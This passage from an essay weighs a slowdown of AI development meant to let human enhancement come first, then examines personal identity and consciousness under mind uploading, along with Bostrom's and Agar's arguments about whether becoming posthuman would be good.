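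### Holding AI back while people improve

The seventh friction is a deliberate slowdown, which some people want to use so that human enhancement comes before machine superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt to the race towards ASI, have suggested enhancing human intelligence in the meantime. Smarter researchers might then work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or recognise that they couldn't. People worried about AI have been interested in this possibility for years. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced Shulman and Bostrom's study, notes that Shulman worked on it while a research fellow there.

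The proposal is more modest than the enhancement trajectory because it doesn't require anyone to become superintelligent. A small rise in the average can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. If every child in a generation gained 3.5 IQ points, about twice as many would score above 145. If they gained 11.5 points, more than nine times as many would. Few parents use IVF, so the real effect would be much smaller, but a few hundred extraordinary researchers might be enough.

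Enhanced researchers wouldn't necessarily use their intelligence to make AI safer. Some might prefer to build ASI quickly, and many of the people who brought the technology this far were already exceptionally clever. Supporters of enhancement can reply that a very able person is more likely to notice a fatal flaw in a plan. That seems plausible for technical mistakes, but less so for mistakes caused by ambition or competition.

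The pause would also have to last a long time. If it began in 2027 and relied on embryos chosen that year, the first people born from them would start research careers around 2050. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year for 25 years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $40,000, even if all work on AI algorithms stopped. Inspectors who began by watching a few giant data centres would eventually have to watch small businesses. Governments could slow this by also limiting chip production, and chips might improve more slowly anyway without demand from AI companies.

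Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries could coordinate even a more limited slowdown, given their economic and military rivalry. A serious accident could shift public opinion, and a ten-year treaty might be worth having for other reasons. But for enhancement to come first, the treaty would have to last until today's embryos were old enough to take over the research.

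## Would the superintelligent being still be the person who set out, and is that worth wanting?

Even if a treaty held AI back for long enough, becoming superintelligent would benefit you only if you survived the enhancement. Schneider argues that if the process removes something essential to you, the sharper mind will belong to someone else, and knowingly choosing it would be "tantamount to suicide". An espresso machine is still the same machine after it is turned off, but not after it melts. Before enhancing yourself, you would similarly need to know which changes you could survive.

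### Four accounts of the person

What you could survive depends on what you are. Turner and Schneider describe four influential answers:

- Soul theory: You are a non-physical mind.
- Psychological theory: You are your memories, beliefs and character, continuing over time.
- Brain theory: You are your living brain and body.
- No-self view: There are thoughts and experiences, but no self that has them.

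These accounts lead to different advice about three imaginary procedures. In the first, surgeons add a small memory chip to an intact brain. In the second, they gradually replace every neuron with an artificial one that does the same job. In the third, a machine scans the brain, destroys it and runs a copy on a computer. The last two are far beyond anything doctors can do now.

| Account | Small implant | Gradual replacement | Uploading by scan and copy |
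|---|---|---|---|
| Soul theory | You survive if your soul stays | You survive if your soul stays | You survive if your soul moves to the computer |
| Psychological theory | You survive if your memories and character do | You survive on the same condition | You may survive, but copies cause trouble |
| Brain theory | You survive | You die at some point | You die |
| No-self view | There is no self to lose | There is no self to lose | There is no self to lose |

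On the soul theory, a person could survive enhancement, but there is no way to check whether they did, since nobody knows how to find out where a soul is.

The more plausible version of the brain theory is that you are a living organ, not a particular set of molecules. The body constantly replaces its molecules, so if you were a particular set of them, you would already have died many times. A living organ can renew its molecules and remain the same organ. But silicon chips aren't living tissue, so a brain that surgeons gradually replaced with chips would eventually stop being that organ.

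On the no-self view, you are in no danger of dying through enhancement, but you also cannot hope to become superintelligent yourself. Schneider notes that someone who holds this view might still choose enhancement because they want the universe to contain more superintelligence.

### What if someone copies the pattern?

Most transhumanists hold a version of the psychological theory that Kurzweil calls patternism. On this view, you are a pattern of information processing, including your memories, your senses and your way of reasoning. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. If he is right, a computer could continue your pattern after your brain was gone.

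Schneider tests this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 2080, you are an astronaut with a mission on a distant planet. A machine scans your brain, destroying it, and another machine on the planet uses the data to build an exact copy. If the scanner had left your brain unharmed, you would still be on Earth, so the person on the planet would be someone else. It would be odd if destroying your brain turned that person into you. Schneider concludes that the copy is never you, even though it has exactly your pattern, so patternism must be false.

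Patternists can't avoid the problem by saying that both people are you. The one on Earth could catch a cold while the other stayed well, and one person can't be both ill and well at the same time.

They could add a rule against branching. Under Parfit's favoured version of the psychological theory, you survive as a future person only if your psychological continuity doesn't split (Weir 2024, *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*). You would then survive on the planet if your brain was destroyed, but not if two people continued your pattern equally well. Under a similar "closest-continuer" theory, you are whichever later person is most closely related to you, normally the one who still has your brain.

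Both theories make your survival depend on events elsewhere. Suppose a technician uploads your mind to Computer 1 and destroys your brain. Under the rule against branching, you survive. But if a colleague in another building uploads the same scan to Computer 2 at the same moment, you don't survive on either. The colleague has in effect killed you by making an extra copy, even though nothing about Computer 1 is different.

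Parfit thought cases like this show that personal identity isn't what matters. If one upload is as good as ordinary survival, adding a second can't make the result as bad as death. He thought we should care instead about whether someone continues our memories, intentions and character, even if two people do so and neither is strictly us.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a man called Dave who has an upload, DigiDave, while his original body lives on as BioDave. Chalmers thinks the best reply for someone who believes in uploading is that Dave survives as both of them, though he is identical to neither. This avoids the contradiction of Dave being identical to two different people, but it leaves open the practical question of which of them owns his house.

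Weir argues that Parfit's view leaves transhumanists with a dilemma. If people are only patterns, their own survival matters much less than they thought, so they have less reason to seek an almost endless posthuman life. If survival matters as much as most people feel it does, people must have something more, such as an indivisible soul, and transhumanists haven't shown that it would move to a computer.

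The dilemma weakens the promise of personal immortality. It also weakens Schneider's challenge, because losing your identity is less like suicide if identity matters little. Parfit still allowed some concern for future people who continue our psychology, though less as the connections fade. On his view, you would have little self-interested reason to create a superintelligence that had almost nothing in common with you, whether or not it was technically you.

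### Replacing the brain slowly

Chalmers's case for gradual uploading uses an example similar to Schneider's patient, whose doctor replaces 1% of her neurons at a time. Each month, doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job. If every step preserves identity, the man with a fully artificial brain after 100 months is still Dave. Anyone who denies that he is still Dave has to say that some step kills him, even if the doctors replace only one neuron at a time.

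A critic could answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly fades away. Chalmers replies that the normal replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing all of us. This reply works against a critic who thinks survival depends on keeping the same matter, but less well against one who thinks that people are living organs, since normal replacement keeps the brain alive and biological.

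Chalmers then asks why the speed should matter. If Dave can survive the process over 100 months, he could presumably survive it over a few hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is hard to distinguish from scanning and copying it. Chalmers therefore has one argument that Dave survives instant uploading and another, based on the case where BioDave lives on, that he doesn't, and they can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards survival, but he would hesitate to have his own brain destroyed and would be happy to upload gradually.

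Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends treating the two procedures differently. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene had argued that the speed of replacement is irrelevant. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and it seems arbitrary to pick a faster speed at which survival turns into death. Weber answers that speed already matters for ordinary objects. A tree can gradually replace its cells and remain the same tree, but instantly destroying all its cells and putting new ones in their place would create a new tree.

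The explanation is what Weber calls immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states produce its later ones. During slow replacement, a working brain keeps itself going at every stage, whereas a copied brain exists mostly because of a scanner and a builder. This is a good reason to prefer gradual uploading. It also answers Schneider's objection that, since both consist of new matter, someone with a fully replaced brain is just like the copy on the planet. The two have very different histories, even though they may be made of the same material.

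Replacing the neurons gradually doesn't entirely remove the duplication problem. Surgeons could keep every neuron they took out and eventually reassemble Dave's old brain. Two people would then have a claim to be Dave, one because his brain had never stopped working and the other because he had all the original parts.

### Do small changes preserve enough of a person?

Chalmers's main argument concerns replacement parts that do the same job as the originals. But enhancements are meant to change what a mind can do, so someone could keep a continuous brain and still lose the memories and character that made them who they were.

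Schneider uses an example that the philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If remembering an experience makes you the person who had it, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

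The usual solution is to say that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to make someone the same person. The general is then the boy because the officer links them. But a long enough chain can connect you to someone with whom you share almost nothing. Becoming a hundred times as intelligent would take 49 rounds of 10% improvement. If each round preserved 99% of what remained of your original memories and traits, you would end up with about 61% of them. At 95% per round, you would end up with about 8%, even though no single round would have seemed drastic.

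Schneider thinks only the extreme cases are clear under patternism. Tiny robots that repaired ageing cells wouldn't threaten your identity, but erasing your whole childhood would. She suspects the path to superintelligence involves the cases in between, such as a chip that improves a law student's memory or a new sense like a bat's echolocation.

Bostrom is more hopeful. If an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs turned into the composer Joseph Haydn, he would have to lose all his own memories and his whole personality. Someone who became posthuman could keep them. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest under these conditions:

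- The changes add abilities or improve them without sacrificing any.
- They happen gradually, and the person freely chooses each one.
- The person can still use their old abilities from time to time.
- They keep their memories and many of their basic desires.
- They keep many of their relationships.
- The change fits the story they tell about their life.

A transformation that missed some of these conditions might still preserve enough. Bostrom points out that adults differ enormously from the babies they once were, but nobody thinks it is bad for a baby to grow up. Walter Glannon had argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because our memories and plans couldn't connect our earlier and later selves over so long a time. Bostrom likewise replies that, by this reasoning, small children should avoid becoming adults.

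The comparison with a baby growing up is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a great change always destroys a person. But unlike a baby, a 40-year-old may have a career, a marriage and convictions to lose. Some of Bostrom's conditions are also much harder to meet for a superintelligence than for someone who only lives longer. For example, it would be difficult to keep a friendship with someone whose thoughts you could no longer follow.

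Better memory may not be enough either. Turner and Schneider discuss the "narrative" view, on which remaining the same person also requires connecting your experiences into a life story. If a wearable camera recorded every day of your life and software did all the interpreting needed to turn the pictures into a story, the result would be a biography rather than an autobiography. Similarly, a superintelligence might have perfect records of your life but regard them as being about someone else, as you would regard your great-grandmother's diary.

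### Would the result be conscious?

Turner and Schneider treat consciousness as a separate question from identity, because an upload could have experiences and still be someone else. An enhanced person could also keep talking and working after their experiences had stopped, and few people would want to survive in that way.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious. If each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, the patient will behave as before and will keep saying that they are conscious. There are then three possibilities:

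- Consciousness disappears suddenly. One tiny replacement would have to turn a fully conscious person into one with no experiences, which seems very unlikely.
- Consciousness fades. The patient might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours were as vivid as ever, so they would have to be badly wrong about their own experience.
- Consciousness continues. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

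He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but adds that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

Schneider has proposed a "chip test" to find out whether a chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace part of a patient's brain that supports consciousness with a chip, and researchers would check whether the patient reports losing any experiences. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), Schneider suggests that the answer may depend on the material, so silicon might work and carbon nanotubes might not.

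If patients said that half their visual field had gone blank, that would be strong evidence that the chip had failed. If they said that nothing had changed, that would be weaker evidence that it had worked, because on Chalmers's assumptions a perfect replacement would make them say this whether or not the experience was still there.

Chalmers's argument also covers only parts that imitate neurons exactly. A device that made someone superintelligent would do things their neurons had never done, so it would have no earlier behaviour to match. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on how a system is organised would probably still expect the enhanced mind to be conscious.

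If chips can't support consciousness, human enhancement may have a limit that AI doesn't. As Schneider told the journalist John Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, consciousness could then be "a sort of design ceiling", and the most intelligent beings on Earth might have no experiences.

### Deciding without knowing

Philosophers disagree widely about survival. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological theory of personal identity, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. In the same survey, 38% leaned towards saying that a traveller survives a teleporter that builds a copy of them from new matter, and 31% leaned towards saying that the traveller dies.

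An experiment probably couldn't settle whether the enhanced being is still you, because a perfect copy would have all your memories and would sincerely say it was you. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility", meaning suspicion of every confident claim about surviving radical enhancement. They want regulators to make companies tell customers about the identity debate, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. Customers might also see a counsellor, as many patients do before a genetic test.

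Turner and Schneider advise leaving the brain in place. People could use biological therapies to keep it healthy for longer, or add devices that support its tissue without replacing it. This is a sensible precaution, because an enhancement that leaves the brain intact and changes the mind slowly is acceptable on both the brain theory and the psychological theory. But they warn that too radical a change might end a person even if no tissue is removed.

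If living tissue limits intelligence, someone who followed this advice might never become superintelligent. Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on the alternative. Schneider told Horgan that she would stick to slow, biological enhancements, but that if she had a month to live, she might try brain chips and hope for the best. A healthy 30-year-old who took the same risk could lose decades of life.

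### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Suppose that you would survive and stay conscious. You might still wonder whether a posthuman life would be any better than the one you have. Bostrom argues that it could be, in roughly these steps:

1. People already value longer health, sharper minds and richer emotional lives, and spend heavily on medicine and education to get them.
2. Those who have the most of an ability often want still more of it. Gifted musicians, for example, tend to work hardest at improving.
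3. They are the best available judges of what more of it would be worth.
4. It would be strange if extra ability stopped being valuable exactly where the present human range ends.
5. Some posthuman lives would therefore probably be very good.
6. Most people could become posthuman without ceasing to exist or breaking their most important commitments.
7. So becoming posthuman could be very good for most people.

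Bostrom presents this as a plausible case that new evidence could overturn. The case doesn't imply that every posthuman life would be good, and he expects some would be wretched.

Bostrom takes some of his evidence from a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% of whom wouldn't give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. Younger people often say they wouldn't want to live that long, but Bostrom gives more weight to the views of people who have experienced old age.

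He also cites a survey in which only 27% of people wanted to live to 100 or more, but 64% said living that long would be worth it even if they had to exercise, watch their diet and avoid alcohol. He suspects that people answered the second question more honestly because it sounded more like a real choice. Another possibility is that mentioning diet and exercise made people imagine a healthier old age.

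The fourth step seems the weakest. A gifted violinist who wants to play better wants more of an art she already loves, but this doesn't show that she would want to make music no human could follow. Bostrom also concedes that talented people may have wanted their ability unusually strongly from the start, which would make them less reliable judges for everyone else. His argument therefore supports the next improvement better than one as distant as superintelligence.

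He also has an argument that doesn't rely on these judges. A tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley has reason to think that the vast land outside contains valuable things. Similarly, there are far more possible posthuman lives than human ones, so it would be surprising if all the best lives were human. This is a good reason to explore, but some of those posthuman lives may have little value, and a person who has changed radically may be unable to change back.

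### Agar's objection

Nicholas Agar accepts enhancement up to about the level of the most capable people and rejects anything far beyond it. According to *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), Agar thinks some experiences and ways of life are valuable for human beings but might not be for other kinds of being. Radical enhancement could therefore improve your intellect but cut you off from the people and causes you now love.

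Bostrom's essay gives a partial answer, suggesting that a person could become posthuman and keep many existing pleasures, commitments and projects. Someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg's difficult music can still enjoy a folk song, and greater abilities would make many promises easier to keep. A scientist with another 200 healthy years could finish work that she would otherwise have to abandon. But Bostrom allows that if a man is devoted to his wife and she strongly objects to having a posthuman husband, becoming one might be bad for him overall.

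Agar's best point is that radical enhancement would change your values, so you might be delighted with the result even if it was a disaster by the standards you had when you chose it. Someone who took a drug that made him love being in prison would be delighted too. This is a problem for Bostrom's third step, because the people who know most about an enhanced life may also be the ones whose values it has changed.

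Blackford replies that people make choices like this all the time. Having a child or joining the army changes what a person cares about, and most of us are open to some change in our values. He also doubts that everyone wants to stay human, since many people resent ageing and the limits of their minds. His reply seems right, and few people would dismiss everything parents say about parenthood because having children has changed them.

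Blackford is also sceptical of Agar's prediction that people who stopped ageing would develop an extreme fear of death that restricted their lives. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, expects the same and admits he is afraid of driving. Blackford suggests that this fear may just be a personal quirk.

Blackford concedes that radical enhancement differs from ordinary choices in an important way. A student who wants to become a doctor can talk to doctors, but the first person to be radically enhanced would be taking a risk with no one to ask for advice. He therefore wants society to start with moderate enhancements and stop to take stock before each further step. He also worries that a sudden change could leave humans and posthumans with little sympathy for each other, which might lead to conflict.

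Going in increments would let later volunteers learn from earlier ones and would expose many dangers before they affected large numbers of people. But it wouldn't fully answer Agar. If people's values shifted slightly with every enhancement, they would judge each step by a slightly different standard. They could approve all 49 rounds and become something they would have rejected at the start. One safeguard would be to consult people who had stopped at earlier stages, including some who had never been enhanced. They might not understand everything the others had gained, but they could notice if their old friends had stopped caring about them.
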